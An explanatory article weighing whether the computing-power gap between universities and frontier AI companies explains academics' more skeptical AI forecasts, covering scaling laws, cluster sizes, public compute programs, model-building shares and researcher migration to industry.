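# The computing gap between universities and AI companies, and whether it explains academics' more skeptical AI forecasts

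## What is the argument about academics, computing power and forecasts?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They reported that university researchers were more skeptical of an explosive loop of AI self-improvement than researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and more often saw fundamental obstacles to it.

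Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI models on far more computing hardware than universities have. Much of the past decade's progress came from scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more hardware. The people who control the largest computing clusters are therefore the first to see the results of further scaling. Academics may doubt fast progress partly because they have seen less of it.

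Call this the exposure explanation. Exposure here means how much a researcher sees of scaling results, whether by running experiments, using the newest models or reading unpublished findings. The explanation has four steps:

1. Academics have less computing power, data and model access than the companies that train the largest models.
2. Academics therefore see fewer scaling results.
3. Academics forecast slower AI progress.
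4. Academics forecast slower progress because they see fewer scaling results.

Nobody seems to have stated all four together. The closest is a 2023 guest post by Allen Hoskins, *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*. Hoskins argues that a lack of money and access leaves academics with "small toy models and older public models", and that they cannot judge the limits of scaling without direct access to the companies' unreleased systems. But a badly informed forecast can be too early or too late, and Hoskins does not show why missing information should push academics toward late dates. Hoskins instead attributes the late dates to other causes, such as careers invested in methods that scaling would make obsolete and habits of mind formed when the field moved slowly.

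Other authors supply parts of the argument. Field and colleagues list "proximity to cutting-edge capabilities" as one source of the divide, along with culture and incentives. A former company scientist told them that a large part of it was "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". The scientist was describing exposure from working inside a company, and did not mention computing power. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) do start from the hardware gap in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, but forecasts are not their subject. They worry that academics will contribute less to research on large models and scrutinize those models less.

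Each step of the argument could be wrong independently of the others, since universities could be short of hardware and still well informed. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, put the insiders' advantage from unreleased models at "at most a few months", because several companies are close to the state of the art and some of them release their models openly. A few months matter little to a forecast about the next three years. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses that inside access is worth about two and a half months of foresight. That figure could be too low for a professor forecasting how fast AI will progress, because Buck talks to company researchers all the time and was estimating the value of the information for making AI safer.

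The claim that academics forecast slower progress could also be false, and 25 interviews cannot settle it. Even if it is true and academics do have less exposure, that may not be the reason for their forecasts. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI program at Cambridge University, suggested to Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go to work at the companies. In that case, they were optimistic before the job gave them more exposure.

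### Compute, FLOP and GPU-hours

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the model text, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program measures the prediction's error. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

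Compute means the computing work that goes into training or running a model, or the hardware available to do it. The work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Researchers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, two measures that are easy to confuse. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

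Many research groups count in GPU-hours instead. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that runs most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, whatever its speed. A thousand GPU-hours can mean one chip running for about six weeks or a thousand chips running for an hour. Because chips have become faster, a GPU-hour provides more FLOP today than it did five years ago.

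### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and so its compute. To get one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final error of each, and fit a curve to the results. The best-known example comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used the results to design a larger model called Chinchilla. Their formula is

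L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and endless data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

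*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives corrected constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table applies them to three models, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before. The GPU-hours are for a chip that sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second.

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute | GPU-hours | Predicted error (L) |
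|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | about 83 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | about 8,300 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | about 830,000 | 1.955 |

An error of 2.530 equals the uncertainty of choosing among 12 or 13 equally likely tokens. An error of 2.131 corresponds to 8 or 9 tokens, 1.955 to about 7, and the floor, E, to about 6.

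An optimist and a skeptic can both find support in these numbers. The part of the error above the floor shrinks to about 44 percent of its former size at each step, and this regularity impresses people. But each step takes a hundred times more compute than the last, and the first lowers the error by 0.40 while the second lowers it by only 0.18. The table also shows the limits of a small budget. Ignoring memory limits, a server with eight such chips would finish the first run in about ten hours, the second in about six weeks, and the third in twelve years.

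The corrected constants for DeepMind's scaling law also bear on the exposure explanation, because outsiders derived them without training a single model, though they depended on a chart that DeepMind had published. Besiroglu, Erdil and their co-authors worked at Epoch AI, a research organization outside DeepMind. They recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colors of the dots in the chart, refitted the formula and found that the original constants did not fit. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding in the printed values made the error worse. Unrounded, the original constants give the same 2.53 as the corrected ones for the smallest model in the table, but 1.90 for the largest. They also imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20.

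The formula has held up reasonably well since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the fitted constants and the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter barely change across three ways of counting the models' parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulties of estimating scaling laws, still describes the fitting method as widely used.

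### From a falling curve to a forecast

Someone who has watched error fall along such a curve over many orders of magnitude of compute has a reason to expect the trend to continue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this reasoning in a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Around 2019, he and some colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They forecast that the trends would continue for models costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, but many people inside and outside OpenAI did not believe them.

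Amodei added that the early sums were about the size of an academic grant. This counts against the exposure explanation, because it means a university group could have produced the original evidence, though it could not have run the expensive models and watched the forecast come true.

People inside the companies also see results before anyone else. According to Buck, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei bases part of his case for fast progress on having watched five years of it from within Anthropic, and part on how the models due in the next few months are developing. Readers outside the company cannot check the evidence about upcoming models when he offers it.

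Published results can also change minds. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay, the independent writer Gwern describes expecting the scaling curves to have started bending by about 100 billion parameters. OpenAI then published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters whose error had fallen as forecast. After reading the paper and spending some time with the model, Gwern concluded that much more scaling would be worthwhile.

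Insiders also see evidence against faster progress. Buck thinks OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that one promising approach, scaling up trial-and-error training on tasks with many steps, would not be enough for massive gains. According to Narayanan and colleagues, news outlets reported in late 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Staff at those companies presumably knew first. Seeing unpublished results makes a forecaster more optimistic only if those results are, on balance, better than outsiders would guess.

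Most forecasts concern abilities such as writing software or proving theorems, but the scaling formula predicts only the average error on the next token. Enthusiasts sometimes overlook this difference. In a 2026 essay, Amodei writes that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities", which is a much larger claim than the formula supports. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, distinguishes between whether scaling will keep delivering gains and whether those gains will suffice for general intelligence. People who agree on the first question can still make forecasts that are decades apart because they disagree on the second.

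Gwern, who expected a great deal from scaling, conceded the point. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, and nobody had predicted that ability from the error curve. Gwern asked which real-world abilities each further drop in error would bring, but had no way to answer. The skeptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* lists continued falls in error as only the first premise of the enthusiasts' argument. Its author expected larger models to remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other skills. That expectation has held up poorly, but people had to see what the larger models could do to find that out, because the error curve alone was not enough to refute it.

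This matters for the exposure explanation because trying a model takes much less compute than training one. Once a company releases a model, professors can try it as soon as everyone else can. A shortage of hardware mainly limits the experiments academics can run themselves, while whether they see unpublished results depends more on who employs them.

### Three groups behind "academic versus industry"

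People who talk about "academia" and "industry" often blur three groups. University staff include professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Industry researchers work at any company that does AI research, from startups to large technology firms. Frontier lab staff are the small part of industry that works at companies training frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given date. Field and colleagues count only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier labs, and they report results separately for current staff, former staff and other industry researchers.

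Large surveys often do not separate academics from people who work at frontier labs. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), one round of a repeated forecasting survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the 277 experts fell into four groups: 97 researchers from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people who work in industry. Frontier labs had no separate group, and the label "computer scientist" does not indicate a person's employer.

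Most industry researchers do not work at a frontier lab and may have no more exposure than a professor. Besiroglu and colleagues found in their study of the compute divide that some industry teams use hardware similar to that of academics, and an engineer at a retail company learns about an unreleased model when the public does. If exposure explains the difference in forecasts, the largest gap should be between frontier lab staff and everyone else, with the rest of industry close to the universities. A survey comparing universities with industry as a whole could therefore show no difference even if exposure matters a great deal. If it did show one, the cause might be something all company researchers share, such as a commercial interest in the technology.

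## How much computing power do universities have compared with AI companies?

Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has one of the largest academic AI clusters in the United States. The cluster has 1,144 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), including 384 H100s and 424 H200s, high-end Nvidia chips of the kind companies use to train large models. In October 2026 Harvard was considering spending roughly $25 million on a second cluster of about the same size, open to the whole university. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, estimated that the purchase could roughly double Harvard's AI computing capacity, but said the sum was not final.

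The largest company sites are about a thousand times bigger. Because they contain several kinds of chips, Epoch AI measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same top speed. The unit is rough because, as Epoch AI explains, it compares chips at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast and imprecise kind, while a chip's usefulness depends on the job. By the end of November 2026, the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Epoch AI put at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 1,019,000, and an Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses had 818,000.

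Epoch estimates these numbers from satellite images, building permits and company statements. About 80 percent of the time, its estimate of a site's power capacity is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An error of that size could affect how the companies rank but would hardly change a comparison with Harvard.

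A single site is still an imperfect measure of a company's computing power, because companies spread their work over many sites and rent capacity from one another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five frontier labs was using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. The last column of the table shows each estimate divided by Harvard's 1,144 GPUs, counting each GPU as an H100. This probably overstates Harvard's computing power, since the 336 chips that are neither H100s nor H200s may be older.

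| Company | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Multiple of the Kempner cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | about 1,520 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | about 1,380 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | about 1,040 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | about 870 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | about 540 |

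These totals include the chips used to serve customers, from which researchers learn little about scaling. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the other half for research, including training. The research half was therefore about 870,000 H100 equivalents, or 760 times the Kempner cluster.

The gap has grown quickly. In 2023 Harvard announced that it was buying 384 H100s (Stanford HAI, *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, 2024). At the end of that year OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents, or about 270 times as many. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had over 1,500 times as many as Harvard's Kempner cluster has now, even though an expansion in 2026 more than doubled the cluster.

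A $25 million purchase is small compared with AI companies' spending, although Sabatini called it "tremendously important". OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, or $25 million every four and a half hours. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so doubling Harvard's hardware would offset about seven months of that growth.

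Even the doubling may be optimistic. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Texas A&M University is spending $45 million on a system with 760 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation. At that price, $25 million would buy about 420. It could buy more if prices have fallen since, or if the Texas A&M sum includes equipment that Harvard already has.

### Who owns the largest AI computers

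Governments and universities used to own most of the world's AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems, using public information. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Partnerships between the two groups owned the rest. A September 2025 update, *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), still put the companies' share at 80 percent.

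The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so one large system can shift the shares. But governments publish details of their machines more readily than companies do, which suggests that the companies' true share is above 80 percent.

Treating public systems as academic also overstates universities' computing power. To enter the dataset, a system needed at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time it began operating. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000. Harvard's present cluster would be too small. The largest public machine, El Capitan, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. It belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which mainly does nuclear weapons research, so few machine learning professors will ever train a model on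 it.

Two studies suggest that the gap is still widening. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year between 2019 and early 2025, while the leading public systems became 1.9 times as powerful. The ratio between them grew by about 40 percent a year. Shu and colleagues studied over 50 US research institutions and estimated yearly growth at about 18 percent for university clusters, 43 percent for national laboratories and 78 percent for industry. Those rates imply that the ratio between industry and universities grows by about 50 percent a year. The two results roughly agree even though the studies define their groups differently, which makes the trend more credible.

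### What researchers used for ordinary papers

Comparing whole organizations exaggerates the difference in computing power between an average professor and an average company researcher. No single researcher at OpenAI gets to use all of its chips, and most company researchers work at much smaller companies.

An older comparison by Besiroglu and colleagues comes closer to the level of individual projects. It looked at the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Teams with at least one industry author used hardware about five times as powerful as that of purely academic teams. Around 30 percent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

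The difference between five and a thousand is mainly because these figures describe the equipment behind a single paper, and many good papers need only a few chips, wherever their authors work. The industry group also mixed frontier labs with ordinary companies and included university teams with a single company co-author. Some of the difference is due to the papers' age, since they predate ChatGPT and the building boom that followed.

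The comparison is also limited because it measured only the hardware's top speed, not how long each team ran it, so a team that used eight chips for a day looks the same as one that used them for three months. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to estimate the total computing work behind a random sample of 519 papers, but could do so for only 109 models.

Both ratios matter for the exposure explanation, but they apply to different people. Under the scaling law in the previous section, five times the compute would shrink the part of a model's error above the floor by about a quarter, and a thousand times would shrink it by about 70 percent. An industry researcher with the fivefold advantage sees results that an academic could match by running the same experiment for five times as long, whereas frontier lab staff can see results that no academic could match by waiting.

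### How long would a university need to train a frontier model?

A short formula shows how much waiting is involved:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip actually reaches. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The example uses these values:

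- **Total FLOP:** 5 × 10^26. This is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which it listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run. Companies rarely publish such figures, so larger runs may exist.
- **Number of chips:** 1,100, roughly the Kempner cluster.
- **Speed per chip:** 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second for 200,000 chips, which comes to this speed for each.
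- **Utilization:** 40 percent, the average that Pilz and colleagues assumed for large training runs.

The cluster would then do 4.4 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second. At that rate, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.14 billion seconds, or 36 years.

The calculation also favors Harvard by assuming that the whole cluster works on this one model day and night, that nothing breaks, and that every chip is as fast as an H100. The run would take 29 years at 50 percent utilization and 48 years at 30 percent. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double each chip's speed and cut the estimate to 18 years, as would adding the second cluster that Harvard is considering, but that is still much longer than a doctorate.

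The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of hardware. For comparison, it includes GPT-3 from 2020, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens using about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Hardware | Chips | Grok 4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner limit for one user | 16 | about 2,500 years | about 19 months |
| Kempner limit for one account | 96 | about 410 years | about 3 months |
| Whole Kempner cluster | 1,100 | 36 years | about 8 days |
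| Isambard-AI, the UK's main public AI supercomputer | 5,444 | about 7 years | about 40 hours |
| xAI's Colossus in March 2025 | 200,000 | about 72 days | about 1 hour |

The GPT-3 column shows that Harvard's cluster could now train, in about a week, a model that only a well-funded company could train in 2020. A university can therefore repeat experiments at the scale that convinced some early believers in scaling, if its other researchers give up the cluster for that week. It can't get close to the current frontier, though, and Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

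Renting chips doesn't close the gap either. Pilz and colleagues point out that public institutions can use company hardware through cloud services, so they may have access to more chips than they own. But the Grok 4 run amounts to about 350 million GPU-hours, which would cost around $700 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. By comparison, Harvard's president has announced $150 million for research across all the fields the new initiative covers, from neuroscience to climate.

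A university would need more than 36 years to reproduce a frontier lab's experience, because the final training run uses only a small part of the lab's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and other work. A university that already knew which ideas had worked could skip many of those experiments. But the experiments may matter more than the final run for the exposure explanation, because outsiders learn about them only if the company publishes them.

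### Engineers, queues and unequal access

Even a university given 100,000 GPUs would struggle to use them for one large model, because that takes people who know how to split a calculation over thousands of chips and keep it running when some of them fail. Besiroglu and colleagues list this expertise as a separate cause of the gap, alongside funding. Companies hire dedicated staff for this work, whereas a doctoral student in machine learning usually works alone or in a small team. Several leading company labs also belong to cloud providers or have partnerships with them, which gives them ready access to both machines and staff.

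These people are expensive to employ. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Priscilla Chan gave $500 million, paid over 15 years, to found the Kempner institute. A Yale University report put the computing part of the gift at $150 million, and Sabatini told the Crimson that this figure includes 15 years of engineers' salaries. Few universities have a donor like that, and they can't easily compete with companies on pay. According to Stanford HAI, an average US computer science professor earned $113,000 a year around 2024, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta earned about $335,000.

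A university cluster also serves hundreds of people with unrelated projects, so its managers have to ration it. Kempner's cluster is one of the best at any university in the country, but its standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at a time, less than 2 percent of the total. An account, which several people may share, can use up to 96. Kempner affiliates get priority over other Harvard researchers. Sabatini described demand across the university as "essentially infinite" and said that projects needing many GPUs for months have been largely absent from academia and "definitely absent from Harvard".

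Harvard is also near the top of a very uneven distribution. In late 2024, according to Stanford HAI, academics with any access to such hardware typically had between one and eight GPUs. Princeton had announced a purchase of 300 H100s, and the University of Texas at Austin had announced a purchase of 600. The survey by Shu and colleagues shows a similar spread in general scientific computing. Purdue's Gautschi cluster has a peak speed about 25 times that of Clemson's Palmetto cluster, and both are among the larger university machines. Only two US universities had a computer among the world's 50 fastest in June 2023. Proportionally, a professor at a small college may be further behind Harvard than Harvard is behind some company research teams.

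Some of the gap reflects choice. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research covers a wider range of topics, many of which need little compute, and that a small improvement in a well-explored area is often worth more to a company than to a university. A professor who works on the theory of learning may use four GPUs because four are enough. Surveys of researchers are a better measure than chip counts of how many academics feel held back by a lack of compute.

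### What public computing programs add

Governments have begun to buy or borrow hardware for researchers who can't get enough of it at their own university. Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and the smaller Dawn at Cambridge. The UK government's call for proposals, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), lists 5,444 H100-type GPUs in Isambard-AI, almost five times as many as Kempner has. Scientists, public bodies and small companies can use both machines for free, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

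In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of the program's first phase by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon (2026) reports the main findings in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. Universities were the heaviest users, with 43 of them running 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations. Capacity was enough to meet demand during the period studied, but London Economics warned that demand was already starting to approach that limit as the government gave more computing time to technology startups.

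Having enough capacity for the projects people proposed is a modest standard. If the 414 university projects had shared Isambard-AI equally and had it to themselves, each would have had about 13 GPUs. That would help a researcher who had four, but it is fewer than Harvard allows a single user. The 2025 call for proposals was for short-term projects, which ruled out the long runs that Sabatini says academia lacks. Researchers who expect to get 13 GPUs will propose projects that fit on them, so we can't learn much from an evaluation of actual use about what they would do with 10,000.

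A companion report by the consultancy Technopolis tried to measure computing demand across the whole UK economy. According to Salmon, it estimated current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and found that national facilities meet about 15 percent of current demand. These figures are inconsistent, because Isambard-AI running nonstop supplies only about 48 million GPU-hours a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of the estimated demand. The 15 percent may apply only to the survey's respondents, who, as Technopolis notes, were disproportionately users of the national machines. The same report estimated that national facilities provide just under a third of the computing academics use. The figures support the claim that these facilities matter to universities, but they don't reliably show how much demand is unmet.

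Britain plans to make the program 20 times larger by 2030. Counting only Isambard-AI, that would mean the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s, roughly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Meanwhile, the existing machines are falling behind. Within a year of the November 2025 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

The United States instead connects researchers with computing time, data and models from agencies and companies through its National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) describes an operations center that the National Science Foundation announced in September 2026 to coordinate this access. A coordinating center can help researchers find computing time faster and put idle university machines to use, but it doesn't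 add chips. Klosowski, who has a stake in the matter because he runs an AI infrastructure project, suggests that universities lend one another spare time on their clusters. He gives no figures for the program's capacity, users or unmet demand, and without them we can't estimate how much of the gap the center will close.

The European Union has less computing power to begin with. Pilz and colleagues counted public and company-owned AI supercomputers there equivalent to about 50,000 H100s as of March 2025. Because their data is incomplete, they think the true figure was probably five to ten times higher. Even then, the EU's AI supercomputers together would have had between one and three times the computing power of the first Colossus.

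AI research is adding to demand for Australia's already overstretched supercomputers, and academics there are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026). The country could also lose public capacity. Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026) reports that an inquiry heard in 2026 that Setonix, the country's most powerful research supercomputer, may close unless the government replaces it.

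## Who builds large models and leads research on them?

Academic labs built about 65 percent of large AI models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. They looked at 650 notable models and counted a model as large if it took more training compute than three quarters of the others from its time. Teams made up only of company researchers have built the most large models since 2017, and in 2022 they built about 81 percent of them.

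A professor in 2012 could find out what a bigger model does by building one of the biggest. Ten years later very few could.

Other measures moved the same way. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* presents a 2023 article in the journal Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who compared companies and universities on several of them:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
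|---|---|---|
| Companies' share of the ten largest models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| How often a company, alone or with a university, had the best model on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| New AI PhDs in North America who went to companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |

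The third row changed much less than the others. Companies came to build almost all large models, but most conference papers in 2020 still had no company author.

The newest count, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is even more lopsided. Of 95 notable models from 2025, companies made 87, universities made one, joint teams made five, and other organizations made two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42. The companies' share was 91.6 percent, hardly higher than the 90 percent for 2024 that *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes from the previous year's index. Universities had already lost almost all of their share by 2024.

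### What counts as a notable model

Stanford HAI takes its list from Epoch AI, which selects the models by hand. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of documentation for the dataset, a model is notable if it passes any one of these tests:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
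- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best model of its time at some task of real interest.
- It has similar historical importance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it to be equally notable.

Two of these tests favor companies almost by definition. One is the cost test, which now requires about $7 million if Grok 4 cost around $700 million to train, as the rough calculation in the previous section suggests. That would rent 1,100 GPUs for more than four months at $2 per GPU-hour. The other is the test of monthly users, which companies pass far more easily because they have customers. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped wide use and deployment from their own criteria because models that qualified only on those grounds, such as the image generator DALL-E, came mostly from companies.

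The citation test is easier for universities to meet, but citations take time to accumulate. Stanford HAI used a copy of the dataset from February 2026, when a model from 2025 had been public for 14 months at most. Very few papers gather 5,000 citations in that time. Recent academic models therefore have to qualify mainly by being the best at something, while recent company models can also qualify by being expensive or popular. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older version of the rules, required only 1,000 citations and had no cost test.

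All this probably pushes the companies' share for 2025 up somewhat, but it can't explain the whole shift. Besiroglu and colleagues found a company share of about 81 percent for 2022 without counting users or deployment, and Ahmed and co-authors found 96 percent for 2021 by ranking models on size alone. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counted 25 state-of-the-art language and vision models from industry teams in 2022 and two from academic teams.

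These results are not fully independent, because Besiroglu and colleagues, Ahmed and co-authors, and Stanford HAI all relied on versions of the same dataset, and Thompson worked on the first two studies. Anything the dataset's curators tend to overlook, such as specialized scientific models, would be missing from all three. Epoch AI, which curates the dataset, warns that its coverage is best for language and vision.

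The counts also change as the curators find more models. The web version of the chapter in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists 59 notable US models and 35 Chinese ones for 2025, while the full chapter lists 50 and 30. When universities have one model on the list, one late addition doubles their total. "Over 90 percent" is a safe summary for 2025, but the counts change too much for the decimal place to mean much.

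### The largest models built outside companies

Some groups outside companies train large models, usually with a national supercomputer. At the time of their study, Besiroglu and colleagues identified ProtT5-XXL, which models protein sequences, as the largest model an academically led team had trained on unlabeled data, which is also how language models are trained. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Training took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the largest company model.

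A more recent example is Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training required about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, or 20 times as much as GPT-3 required. Harvard's Kempner cluster would need more than five months to do the same computation.

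Grok 4 took about 80 times as much compute to train as Apertus. That gap is much smaller than the thousandfold gap between a frontier lab's chips and Harvard's. Compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, so Apertus is a little under three years behind Grok 4 in scale. The people who trained Apertus are among the few academics with first-hand experience of a scale that the leading companies had reached by about the end of 2022.

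OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks and credits them to careful selection of training data. "Comparable" overstates the result on at least one of them, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, where Stanford HAI's chart puts OLMo 3 at 78.1 percent and every other model shown above 91 percent.

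OLMo also took far less compute. It would have needed about 2,600 trillion tokens to match Grok 4's training compute, while leading models train on tens of trillions. If OLMo had trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus did, its main training run would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.6 percent of Grok 4's total. These estimates leave out later training in step-by-step reasoning, but that stage would have to use well over a hundred times as much compute as the main run to reach Grok 4's total.

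China is a partial exception to the dominance of companies. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organizations built a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry. They highlighted the money and compute that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored lab, gave to such projects. Chinese universities are still unusually active. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the notable models of 2025, as many as DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies. Most of Tsinghua's four were probably joint projects, because universities made only one notable model on their own that year.

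Joint projects between universities and companies account for about 20 percent of large models since 2012 in Besiroglu and colleagues' data, up from single digits in the early 2000s. A professor on such a team can see results from hardware that no university owns. The same researchers suspect, though, that many joint projects are a step toward a company job.

### Where the researchers went

In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold a startup from his lab to Google and went to work there with two of his graduate students. Ahmed and co-authors found that the number of AI professors leaving North American universities for companies rose eightfold from 2006, much faster than the total number of computer science professors.

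*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on researchers' moves from universities to companies. It follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades by linking their publications to Census Bureau employment records. By 2019, 68 percent worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Moves from universities to companies sped up after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

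Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to move to companies. After adjusting for inflation, yearly earnings among the best-paid 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, while those of the best-paid academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who moved to a company earned 63 percent more than similar researchers who moved between universities.

Researchers who left universities published 65 percent fewer papers a year on average, while their patents rose more than sixfold. When a researcher leaves, the remaining academics therefore lose a colleague and most of the papers that person would otherwise have published, which reduces what they can learn about large models.

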